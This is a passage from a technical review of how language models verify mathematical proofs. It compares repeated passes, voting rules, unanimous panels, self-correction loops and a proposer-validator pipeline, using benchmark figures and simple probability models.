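Indirect evidence also comes from an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro rewrote its own proofs in response to the verifier's objections. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), it scored 13 points out of 42 without verification, 17 with twelve simple passes and 22 with progressive checks. The ranking of the methods is tentative because the team graded one final proof per problem for each method, and on the fifth problem the model scored lower with either kind of verification than with none.

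### False alarms that were real errors

A verifier might repeatedly reject the same "correct" solution because the solution is actually wrong. The Tsinghua team examined cases in which progressive verification had rejected a solution that the benchmark labelled correct, and sorted them by whether the reported error was real:

| Model | Cases reviewed | No real error | Minor error | Critical error |
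|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

The team concludes that most of the stronger models' apparent false alarms identified critical errors that the human annotators had missed. This is true of the three models combined (27 of 50 cases), but not of GPT-5 (9 of 20) or GPT-5-mini (exactly half) individually. Still, only 8 of the 50 complaints were baseless, so pessimistic aggregation probably lowers strong models' true TPR by less than the measured amount.

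Almost all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's false alarms were nonsense. It must still reject wrong solutions much more often than correct ones, because its balanced F1 is 0.79 and indiscriminate rejection can't score above 0.5. But whole-solution scoring doesn't check its reasons, and some of its rejections of wrong solutions may be just as baseless.

The audit was limited because it covered only disagreements in one direction. The team didn't look for sound solutions among those labelled wrong, which would have counted against the verifier. The reviewers also saw the model's complaint, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it.

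Nie and colleagues ran a more balanced check on another benchmark, Hard2Verify, by re-examining all 200 solutions, whatever their label. They changed five labels, all from correct to wrong, which reduced the number of correct solutions from 42 to 37. One of the five solutions concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. It wrongly claimed that every cut must run all the way across. If the top half is one rectangle and a vertical cut splits the bottom half into two, that cut stops halfway up, yet no three rectangles share a corner.

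With the corrected labels, GPT-5-mini comes close to the ideal pessimistic verifier. In Nie and colleagues' tests, sixteen passes per solution raised its TNR on Hard2Verify from 66.3% to 82.9% without rejecting any of the 37 correct solutions. All sixteen passes still accepted about one wrong solution in six, whereas independent passes would have caught practically every error.

### A unanimous panel at the Mathematical Olympiad

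NVIDIA applied a strict version of the rule at the 2026 IMO. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote, checked and revised proofs without using proof-checking software. The system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold.

Two versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model served as verifiers during the search. NVIDIA had fine-tuned one on examples of proofs and proof checks (SFT) and used reinforcement learning (RL) to train the other to write proofs. Each gave a proof eight independent scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, where 1 meant a complete and correct proof. The system accepted a proof only if all sixteen scores were 1.

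Moshkov and colleagues chose this rule because a false acceptance did more harm than a false rejection. A false acceptance would end the search with an invalid proof, while a wrongly rejected proof usually stayed near the top of the candidate pool, where the system could revise it or submit it at the end if it found nothing better.

They later audited the rule on 300 proofs from a set of 30 practice problems. These were all 25 proofs that the panel had accepted and 275 others with a range of scores. Three outside models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, acted as a jury, and a proof counted as correct only if the jury gave it full marks. The audit also tested the general release of Nemotron (GA), which hadn't acted as a verifier in the search.

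| Verifiers | Scores of 1 needed | TNR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 8 of 8 | 68.4% | 77.2% |
| RL | 8 of 8 | 87.6% | 35.8% |
| SFT | 8 of 8 | 95.5% | 30.9% |
| GA + SFT | 16 of 16 | 96.6% | 24.4% |
| RL + SFT (used at the IMO) | 16 of 16 | 98.9% | 18.7% |
| GA + RL + SFT | 24 of 24 | 98.9% | 17.1% |
| RL + SFT | 14 of 16 | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| RL + SFT | 12 of 16 | 74.6% | 69.1% |

The competition panel accepted only two wrong proofs, but it rejected about four-fifths of the correct ones. Its balanced F1 is only about 0.31, compared with 0.73 for GA alone. Yet GA would have been a poor judge of when to stop searching, since it accepted almost a third of the wrong proofs. (The audit set contained an unusual number of difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the rates are useful for comparing rules but don't describe the panel's performance on ordinary proofs.)

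Adding GA's eight scores to the panel made it slightly worse. GA is permissive, and it rejected only two of the proofs that the two stricter verifiers had accepted, both of which were correct. RL was far more useful than GA alongside SFT. Of the eight wrong proofs that SFT accepted on its own, RL rejected six and GA only two. When acceptance must be unanimous, adding a verifier helps only if it rejects wrong proofs that the others accept.

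Relaxing the rule to require only 14 scores of 1 also had a serious drawback, because about half of the additional proofs the panel accepted were wrong.

The two wrong proofs that got past the panel also received full scores from GA, so all 24 judgements were favourable. One had a minor flaw in its quantifiers, and the jury gave it six points out of seven. The other got zero because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and claimed an optimum that a counterexample refutes. More passes by the same three models would probably not have exposed either error.

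The jury may share some of these blind spots. At the end of the IMO, the Nemotron verifiers' average scores and the jury's grades both implied a total of about 32 points. The official total was 30, and the whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6. If the jury is too generous in the same places as the panel, the audit overstates the panel's TNR. The unanimity rule did better than the average scores. The system stopped early on four problems after unanimous acceptance, and all four proofs received full marks. It kept searching on Problems 3 and 6 until time ran out, and its submissions earned one point each.

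### Repeated passes over research proofs

Research proofs are longer than olympiad proofs and have more places where an error can go unnoticed. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had a model rewrite each proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checked the modules separately, and a further call combined the reports. They repeated the process k times and kept every error that any run reported.

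Barkallah and colleagues measured recall, the share of real errors the verifier finds, and precision, the share of its error reports that are right. An extra run can add reports but never remove one, so recall cannot fall as k increases. Precision tends to fall, because false reports accumulate too. The researchers therefore treat k as adjustable. An author checking a paper before publication might choose a high k, while someone with little time to investigate reports might choose a low one.

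With eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify, the proposed method and an ordinary verifier both found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the proposed method reported 28% fewer false errors per proof. On 100 research papers whose authors later acknowledged errors, both verifiers missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

They then gave GPT-5.5 sixteen research-level proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors. This time a match required the reason for the error as well as its location. Extra runs added almost nothing to the ordinary verifier's recall of 0.54. The modular method, which rewrites the proof, started at 0.66 and rose to 0.71 with extra runs, a gain of about one error. Rewriting therefore helped more than repetition. The sample is small, but GPT-5.5 seems to have found much the same errors each time it read the same text.

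### Averaging scores instead of counting verdicts

A verifier can give a graded score instead of a verdict, and a program can average the scores from several passes. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI agents' attempts at command-line tasks, measuring how often the verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one. This is a ranking task, so it bears only indirectly on accepting or rejecting proofs.

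Their method averages all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to its token, instead of using only the score the model prints. If the probability is split between 4 and 5, the result might be 4.4, where an ordinary judge would give 4. Ordinary scores produced ties in 26.7% of the comparisons, while the weighted scores produced none.

Averaging 16 passes instead of relying on one raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. The gain comes from reducing random error, whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/K for K passes, but averaging does not remove any bias that the passes share. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to such correlated biases on harder examples. They also had the verifier score each attempt on three criteria: whether it met the specification, whether its output was right and whether its logs showed errors. Each criterion alone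 gave an accuracy between 75.2% and 76.4%, and averaging all three gave 78.3%. As in NVIDIA's panel, different checks can add information that repeating one check does not.

### Where voting saturates

Majority voting and pessimistic aggregation are two settings of a rule that rejects a solution if at least m of n votes are against it. Pessimistic aggregation sets m = 1. Nie and colleagues also tested the opposite extreme, m = n, which they call optimistic voting. A tuned version picks the best m for a given limit on false rejections. The table shows the TNR of gpt-oss-120b with 16 votes when a rule may reject at most 5% of correct solutions. Putnam100 contains 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, and FirstProof-Eval contains 94 solutions to research problems.

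| Rule | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Optimistic | 19.7% | 33.3% | 29.8% |
| Tuned | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |

The zeros mean that pessimistic voting exceeded the 5% limit, so Nie and colleagues treated the verifier as one that accepts everything. A single pass of gpt-oss-120b rejected more than 10% of the correct Putnam solutions, and the formula predicts trouble at false-alarm rates in that range. Pessimistic aggregation suited GPT-5-mini on Hard2Verify because the model raised almost no false alarms there. The method doesn't suit every verifier, and it can fail badly where losing a correct solution matters a lot.

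Tuning m helps, but adding votes soon stops helping. With the first 16 recorded votes on each Putnam solution, the tuned rule caught 41.4% of the wrong solutions, and with 64 votes it caught 39.7%. On FirstProof-Eval, it caught 35.6% with either number of votes. Extra votes give a better estimate of how often the model would reject a particular solution. But if the model rejects some correct solutions more often than some wrong ones, no value of m can separate all the correct solutions from all the wrong ones, even with a perfect estimate.

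Even the tuned figures are somewhat too favorable, because Nie and colleagues chose m using the same solutions they tested it on. They also chose m using 100 other correct Putnam solutions, as a user would have to. Keeping false rejections below 5% with reasonable confidence would then have required more than 16 votes out of 16, so the rule could reject nothing. With a limit of 10%, the rule required 15 votes and caught 29.3% of the wrong solutions.

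A panel of different models can have the same problem. Iyengar analysed eight language models' verdicts on answers to the competition problems in MATH-500 and the science questions in GPQA, and simulated each call by picking one of the eight models at random. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight models accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Replacing one call with a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones.

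Whether this makes an accepted answer more trustworthy depends on which rate grows by the larger factor. Let F₁ and F₉ be the acceptance rates for wrong answers with one call and with nine, and T₁ and T₉ the rates for correct answers. On any one problem, the majority lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct if

F₉ / F₁ > T₉ / T₁

On MATH-500 as a whole, the two ratios were 1.052 and 1.026, so the extra votes favoured the wrong answers. The practical effect was close to zero because nine calls helped on some problems and hurt on others. On GPQA, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. Using the majority there raised the system's rate of correct submissions by 4.8 percentage points when it chose among 64 candidate answers.

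Iyengar therefore warns against assuming that several judges' votes converge on the truth, and recommends remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever a different model writes the solutions. Stronger models' mistakes tend to be harder to catch. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

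## The case that further rounds add little or do harm

Sceptics of repeated self-critique argue that further rounds give the verifier no new evidence about whether the solution is correct. Each round adds only the verifier's own verdict and reasoning, which it derived from the same problem and solution. The verifier may therefore repeat an earlier mistake or change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

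Further rounds of self-critique could help even though they add no new evidence, because a model doesn't extract everything from a proof in one reading. A longer chain of thought adds no evidence either, yet higher reasoning effort improved verdicts in the tests by Pandit and colleagues. Whether further rounds do help depends on how often models correct their wrong verdicts and how often they abandon right ones.

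### The dispute over self-correction

The dispute began after several papers in 2023 reported that language models reasoned better when they criticised and revised their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, objected that two of the best-known experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Because revision stops once an answer is correct, the model can fix wrong answers without any risk of spoiling right ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with this help, but fell to 38.1% after one round without it.

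In the version without outside help, the model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and used the review to answer again. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Task | First answer | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
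| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every model finished with lower accuracy than it started with on both tasks. Some of the losses are very small. All the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per task, and GPT-4-Turbo finished just two or three questions lower on each. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the review prompt. With three different prompts, Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K after one revision was 43.5%, 46.5% or 58.0%, all below its original 62.0%.

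On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often made a right one wrong than corrected a mistake. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't properly judge their own reasoning. But the experiment measured only the revised answers, so it supports this claim about verification indirectly at best.

Others soon disagreed. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reported gains from self-correction, and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) links the reported losses to poor prompts. Training may also help. For *SRPO* (2026), which trains models to reflect on their attempts, two annotators examined 50 failed first attempts. Reflection led to a correct result in 52–58% of them. The sample included no successful first attempts, so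 it can't show how often reflection would have spoiled them.

### A two-state model of verdicts

These conflicting results can all be true, because the effect of another round also depends on the starting accuracy. With a as the share of verdicts that are right, r as the chance that a round corrects a wrong verdict and d as the chance that it spoils a right one, the earlier formula for self-checking becomes

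a′ = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

Accuracy tends towards the limit

a* = r / (r + d)

The distance to this limit shrinks by the same factor each time:

a_t − a* = (1 − r − d)^t × (a_0 − a*)

Here a_0 is the accuracy of the first verdicts and a_t the accuracy after t further rounds. Further rounds raise accuracy if it starts below a* and lower it if it starts above. (This assumes that r + d is less than 1. Otherwise accuracy can overshoot the limit.)

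Suppose 60% of the first verdicts are right, and each further round corrects a wrong verdict with probability r and overturns a right one with probability d. With r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, accuracy rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 after one further round and 0.696 after two, with a limit of 0.75. With r = d = 0.1, it falls to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 after one round, with a limit of 0.5. Accuracy falls in this second case even though right and wrong verdicts are equally likely to change, because more of the first verdicts are right than wrong.

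If 90% of the first verifier's initial verdicts were right, one further round would also lower its accuracy, to 84%. So a method that helps a weak verifier can hurt a strong one, even if both have the same r and d.

Yang and colleagues derived this model for answers rather than verdicts. They measured the two rates in one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, for eight models and eight datasets. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. In another test, they gave Llama-3-8B starting answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct, and accuracy converged to the same level each time. They call this level an upper bound, although accuracy fell to it when all the starting answers were correct.

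In their setup, as in the one Guo and colleagues use for verdicts, the model receives output only from the previous round, but Guo and colleagues' verifiers also receive the reasoning behind that output. A wrong verdict with a persuasive argument may be harder to correct than one with an obvious slip, but the model treats the two alike.

Constant rates also rule out a rise followed by a fall, as Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, which derives the same limit for repairs. Such a peak can appear if some solutions are harder to judge than others. Suppose r is 0.6 on half of the solutions and 0 on the other half, where the verifier never recovers from a wrong verdict. The average r is still 0.3, and d is 0.1 on both halves.

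| Rates | First verdicts | After one further round | After two | After three | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.3, d = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| r = d = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| r = 0.6 or 0, d = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

After one further round, the mixed case looks exactly like the favourable one. In later rounds, the verifier runs out of mistakes it can correct on the easier half, but on the harder half it keeps changing right verdicts to wrong ones and never changes them back. An experimenter who measured only one further round would predict that accuracy approaches 75% as rounds are added, but it actually approaches 43%.

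Verdict changes should also be measured separately for correct and wrong solutions, because changing an acceptance to a rejection corrects a mistake if the solution is wrong and makes one if it is correct. Further rounds are useful only if the verifier changes its verdicts in response to the mathematics. Suppose instead that in each round it changes 30% of acceptances to rejections and 10% of rejections to acceptances, whether or not the solution is correct. Over many rounds, the share of wrong solutions it rejects (TNR) tends to 75% and the share of correct solutions it accepts (TPR) tends to 25%, for a balanced F1 of only 0.375. Plain accuracy could still rise on a test made up mostly of wrong solutions.

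Verifiers usually have more room to improve on wrong solutions than on correct ones. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that language models acting as judges tend to confirm answers and judge correct ones more accurately than incorrect ones. A second round that makes a lenient verifier stricter may therefore help at first, but if the verifier rejects more solutions in every round, it will eventually reject too many correct ones.

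### Verifiers in correction loops

Much of the recent evidence comes from loops in which a model judges its solution, rewrites it if necessary, and judges the new version. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) built such a loop in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. The model writes a solution one step at a time and then checks it. If it rejects the solution, it looks for the first wrong step, discards that step and everything after it, and continues from the remaining steps. The loop ends when the model accepts a solution or can't find a wrong step.

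They tested eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Over successive iterations, the verifiers rejected a growing share of the wrong solutions (TNR, or specificity in the paper) but accepted far fewer of the correct ones (TPR, or recall). The overall accuracy of the verdicts stayed between 70% and 87%.

This pattern may arise because the verifier becomes more likely to reject a given solution in later iterations, but selection could produce much the same result. Accepted solutions leave the loop, so the later iterations contain only problems on which the verifier has already rejected an attempt. Suppose there are 100 correct solutions. 80 are easy to recognise, and the verifier accepts each with probability 0.95. The other 20 are hard to recognise, and it accepts each with probability 0.2. On average, it accepts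 80 solutions in the first iteration, leaving four easy ones and 16 hard ones. If rewriting leaves these correct and just as easy or hard to recognise, the verifier accepts an average of seven in the next iteration, so the measured TPR drops from 80% to 35% although the verifier hasn't changed.

The experiment is weak evidence against having a verifier recheck its own verdicts, because the solution changed between checks and the verifier never saw its previous verdict. The loop also helped overall, with an average gain of 3.3 percentage points. It repaired 10.8% of the solutions that were initially wrong and spoiled 3.9% of those that were right. At those rates, it would help any model whose initial accuracy was below about 73%.

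Most of that gain came from OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which improved by 10.4 and 11.1 points. None of the six Llama and Qwen models gained more than 2.4 points. Samanta and colleagues had turned off the hidden reasoning that gpt-oss normally does before it writes a solution, so the loop may partly have replaced that reasoning.

The loop worked much better, with gains of 15 to 31 points, when the researchers told the model which of its solutions were wrong. The model still had to find and repair the error, so poor verdicts must account for much of the difference. This supports Huang and colleagues' diagnosis that judging is the weak point, though it doesn't show whether judging the same solution again would improve the verdict.

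Models can do worse still when they answer questions about medical images. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models, which process images as well as text, on 696 questions each from two datasets. After answering a question, the model judged its own answer without access to the earlier conversation. Its verdict and explanation went into the next prompt, and the model answered again, for up to five turns.

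By the fifth turn, between 75.9% and 98.5% of the initially wrong answers had received at least one false acceptance, depending on the model. Accuracy fell for five of the six models, with the largest drop, 17.2 points, for Qwen3-VL-8B. In a larger run on five datasets, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

The acceptance figures are weaker evidence against repetition than they seem. Across the study, the verifiers accepted 71.0% of wrong answers in a single pass. At that rate, five independent checks would accept a wrong answer at least once 99.8% of the time. A lenient verifier can therefore be expected to have a high cumulative acceptance rate even if its judgement doesn't get worse from turn to turn.

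By the end of the loop, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were wrong and accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% had been corrected. The prompt may have hurt results for answers that were right, because its template includes a request for "a corrected answer" regardless of the verdict.

Jin and colleagues also found that the models were especially lenient towards their own mistakes. All six models judged one another's wrong answers without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a verifier accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own.

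Guo and colleagues' second-round prompt attributes the earlier verdict to a different verifier. This change of label may not be enough to make a model review its own verdict impartially, because Jin and colleagues' models favoured their own errors even though the prompt hid who had written the answers. However, Jin and colleagues tested only answers, and nobody seems to have run the same test on verdicts.

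In a further experiment, the researchers hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again. In 79.0% of cases, the model gave an answer that matched or was compatible with the original error. This supports the sceptics' claim that models repeat their mistakes, but it also counts against parallel sampling, because independent passes by the same model would often share the error.

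The study gives only indirect evidence about proof checking, because the answers changed from turn to turn and each check started afresh. The models were also small and, on average, barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. An image question also offers less to check than a written proof, which sets out steps that the verifier can test individually. To judge whether an X-ray shows a fracture, the verifier has to look for the fracture again.

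### Forced revision and routine re-checking

Reasoning models also revise their work within a single chain of thought. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, tested whether more revision would help. They took finished solutions to 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and removed the final answer. They then added "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model gave the higher probability, to make the model continue reasoning, and repeated this 40 times.

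Two of the five models, QwQ and R1-Distill-1.5B, became steadily less accurate. The other three, R1-Distill-14B, R1-Distill-32B and LIMO, improved at first and then fluctuated without further gains. All five corrected fewer than 10% of their wrong answers, and for the three that improved, this figure stopped rising after about ten revisions. The gains came mainly from solutions that were initially short, which suggests that the early revisions made up for first attempts that were too short.

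When the original answer was wrong, the stronger models usually kept it. R1-Distill-32B did so in 72% of revisions and R1-Distill-14B in 70%. QwQ kept its wrong answers in only 32%, but it seldom replaced them with right ones. It lost accuracy because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Changing answers more often is therefore not an advantage in itself.

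The model was revising solutions in this experiment, and each revision was added to everything it had already written. The experiment therefore bears more directly on very long reasoning than on separate rounds of verification. The prompt in Guo and colleagues' procedure doesn't grow with every round, and it instructs the verifier to look for mistakes, while "Wait" doesn't specify what the model should do differently.

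In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the checks that models make unprompted. They collected four reasoning models' solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-5 label the individual steps. Reflection, where a model comments on or reconsiders its own reasoning, often made up about a third of all steps. For Qwen3-8B, between 40% and 58% of these reflections re-checked an earlier result, and most of the rest changed strategy.

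About 85–95% of the re-checks only confirmed the earlier result. The researchers then built a system that detects when a model is about to re-check something and looks up the results of similar past checks. If those checks had rarely found an error, the system prompted the model to skip the re-check. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% at about the same accuracy.

Checking can be useful even when most checks confirm the result, because most intermediate results are right and a good check should confirm them. If 5% of checks find an error, the chance that at least one of ten independent checks in a solution finds one is about 40%. Accuracy held when Long and colleagues suppressed some checks, but they suppressed only those that past cases suggested were unnecessary, so the model may still need the others.

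The model in this study checked intermediate results while writing a solution. It did not revise a finished verdict or start a new round. The study is still relevant to verifiers that reason at length. If a verifier has already repeated most of its calculations before its first verdict, a second round will mostly repeat them again. Rechecking routine algebra is probably the least useful, and a verifier prompted to re-examine every paragraph would have to do a lot of it.

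### Why a verdict might improve when a solution doesn't

None of these experiments had a model reconsider its verdict on an unchanged solution. Defenders of self-checking can reply that reconsidering a verdict is easier than revising a solution. A model can correct a false acceptance just by noticing the error, whereas repairing the solution also requires finding an argument that works, which may be beyond it. Zeng and colleagues cite a long-standing view that evaluating a solution is inherently easier than producing a correct one.

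Samanta and colleagues' figures give this reply some support. In their first check, the models rejected 55% of the wrong solutions and 11% of the correct ones, a ratio of five to one. By the end of the loop, they had corrected 10.8% of the wrong solutions and made 3.9% of the correct ones wrong, a ratio of less than three to one. A study that measures only the final solutions can therefore underestimate how well a model tells right solutions from wrong ones.

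One model also appears on both sides of the comparison. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B repaired fewer than 10% of its wrong answers in Zeng and colleagues' test, but in Guo and colleagues' experiments, self-checking raised its verification score by 10.6 points over a single pass. (That gain includes the effect of a vote among five verifiers, so the further rounds can't take all the credit.)

A written critique also gives the verifier a specific claim to test in the second round. In the example of Julia's spoons, the verifiers learned where to look from the mistaken critiques, even though these contained no new evidence. A solution to a hard problem rarely comes with such a narrow claim to check, and a model that reconsiders it may have to search for a different approach.

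But further rounds can also spoil a correct verdict more easily than a correct solution. When a verifier wrongly rejects a correct solution, the verdict is immediately wrong, but a model that then rewrites the solution may well reach the right answer again. This probably helps explain why the loop in Samanta and colleagues' experiment spoiled so few correct solutions even though the verifiers rejected many of them along the way.

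Random changes also matter more when there are only two possible verdicts. A model that abandons a wrong numerical answer can easily arrive at another wrong one, but a verifier that changes an accept-or-reject verdict always turns a wrong verdict right or a right one wrong. If it changes its verdict at random 10% of the time, then r = d = 0.1 and its accuracy drifts towards 50% over repeated rounds. In first-error identification, random changes correct fewer mistakes, because a verifier can move from one wrong step to another.

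The reply therefore makes it plausible that r is higher for verdicts than for solutions, but d may be higher too, and the limit depends on their ratio. Guo and colleagues' improved scores suggest that their verifiers corrected more mistakes than they introduced, at least on their benchmarks. But r and d can't be calculated from balanced F1 alone. To estimate them, Guo and colleagues would have to count the verdicts that changed in each direction in every round, separately for correct and wrong solutions.

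## The case for giving the second round a different task

A second round can do a different task from the first. In OSVerify, which Nie and colleagues released in October 2026, one stage searches a solution for possible errors, and another judges whether each alleged error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The judging stage does not have to decide whether the whole solution is correct. Nie and colleagues expect this narrower task to be easier, much as checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

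### Proposing errors

The searching stage, called the proposer, is meant to list at least one error that invalidates the solution, for as many wrong solutions as possible. A model first splits the solution into two consecutive parts, then keeps splitting each part until it reaches a maximum depth or judges the part too simple to divide. Nie and colleagues used a depth of two in their main tests, which gives up to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pieces, counting the whole solution. The proposer makes one call for each piece, and every call also includes the problem and the full solution, because a step can look wrong out of context.

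The layout resembles progressive pessimistic verification, but here a reported error doesn't lead straight to rejection, so the proposer can report errors it is unsure about. It is prompted to skip typos and routine algebra but to "err toward flagging" an essential step that lacks a justification. For each alleged error, it must quote the passage, explain what is wrong and describe how it affects the result. On the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-120b reported 672 alleged errors, about 3.4 per solution.

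### Judging one error at a time

The judging stage, called the validator, receives the problem, the full solution and one alleged error. It labels the error as not real, minor or substantial. Its prompt has the opposite bias to the proposer's: "False FAIL is worse than missed FAIL." If an allegation relies on a counterexample, the validator must check that the counterexample meets every condition of the claim.

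The boundary between minor and substantial flaws depends on the benchmark. On Hard2Verify, a missing nontrivial argument counts as substantial, while the validator accepts expert-level sketches on FirstProof-Eval's research problems. Nie and colleagues applied the same standards to the voting baseline.

The validator judges each alleged error e several times, usually 16. The share of samples that call the error substantial is an estimate of the probability p(e), and the highest of these probabilities is the solution's rejection score:

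s(x, y) = max p(e), taken over all alleged errors e

A program rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold t. Suppose the proposer reports three errors, which are judged substantial in 2, 13 and 0 of the 16 samples respectively. The score is the highest of these fractions, 13/16 or 0.81, so a threshold of 0.75 leads to rejection. The average over the three errors would be only 0.31, even though one serious error is enough to invalidate a proof.

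A subtle error goes to the validator if even one proposer call reports it, so the calls that miss it can't outvote the one that finds it. All 16 votes then concern that error.

But as with extra passes under pessimistic aggregation, every extra allegation is another chance to reject a correct solution. If each false allegation independently has a 2% chance of reaching the threshold, a correct solution with ten of them has an 18% chance of rejection. The validator also can't find anything the proposer missed. If the proposer finds a serious error in 85% of wrong solutions, even a perfect validator will reject only those 85%.

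### Is a named error easier to judge?

A verifier has to search the whole solution to find an error, but it only has to test one claim once someone has named the error. Nie and colleagues measured the difference with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

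On FirstProof-Eval, with 15 votes per item, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged alleged errors. But the two scores are based on different items and labels. For solutions, the model had to separate 59 wrong ones from 35 correct ones, as labelled by humans. For alleged errors, it had to separate substantial errors from minor or imaginary ones, as labelled by GPT-6 Astra. Some imaginary errors may be easy to dismiss, and the second score leaves out errors that the proposer missed. The 0.90 therefore shows that the model is good at judging alleged errors, but not how much dividing the work improves verdicts on solutions.

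### Results against voting

The rejection rates for whole solutions are better evidence on that question. The table shows the percentage of wrong solutions rejected (TNR) when each method may reject at most 5% of correct ones. Voting uses 16 verdicts per solution with a tuned threshold, and OSVerify uses 16 votes per alleged error.

| Model and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
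|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, voting | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, voting | 58.1 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, OSVerify | 82.9 | 85.7 | 60.0 |

With gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify halves the number of wrong Putnam solutions that reach an expert. Its smallest gain over voting is 2.8 points, for GPT-5-mini on Hard2Verify, where the model already raised almost no false alarms, so the validator had little to filter out.

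OSVerify still outperforms voting when Nie and colleagues set the thresholds on the 100 separate correct Putnam solutions instead of the test solutions. Under a 5% limit, OSVerify caught 77.6% of the wrong solutions and voting caught 0%. Under a 10% limit, they caught 81.0% and 29.3%, respectively. OSVerify rejected two of the 50 correct solutions under the 5% limit.

Voting separately on each alleged error doesn't remove mistakes that the samples share. When Nie and colleagues allowed no false rejections on Putnam100, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b couldn't reject any solution, because all 16 samples had confirmed a false allegation against at least one correct solution.

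Training the validator fixed this, raising the TNR under the zero limit to 85.8%. Nie and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 1,687 alleged errors, rewarding it when its label matched the target. The target was "false" for every allegation against a correct solution. For an allegation against a wrong solution, the target was "substantial" if a model with access to a reference answer confirmed the allegation at least three times out of five.

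The large gain on Putnam100 may not be entirely due to better mathematics. All the correct solutions in that set are official ones, and language models wrote all the wrong ones. If the Putnam solutions used in training have the same sources, the validator could have learned to dismiss complaints about text that looks official. On Hard2Verify, where language models wrote every solution, training slightly lowered the TNR. Nie and colleagues offer another explanation for this, that the untrained validator was already confirming nearly everything useful the proposer found.

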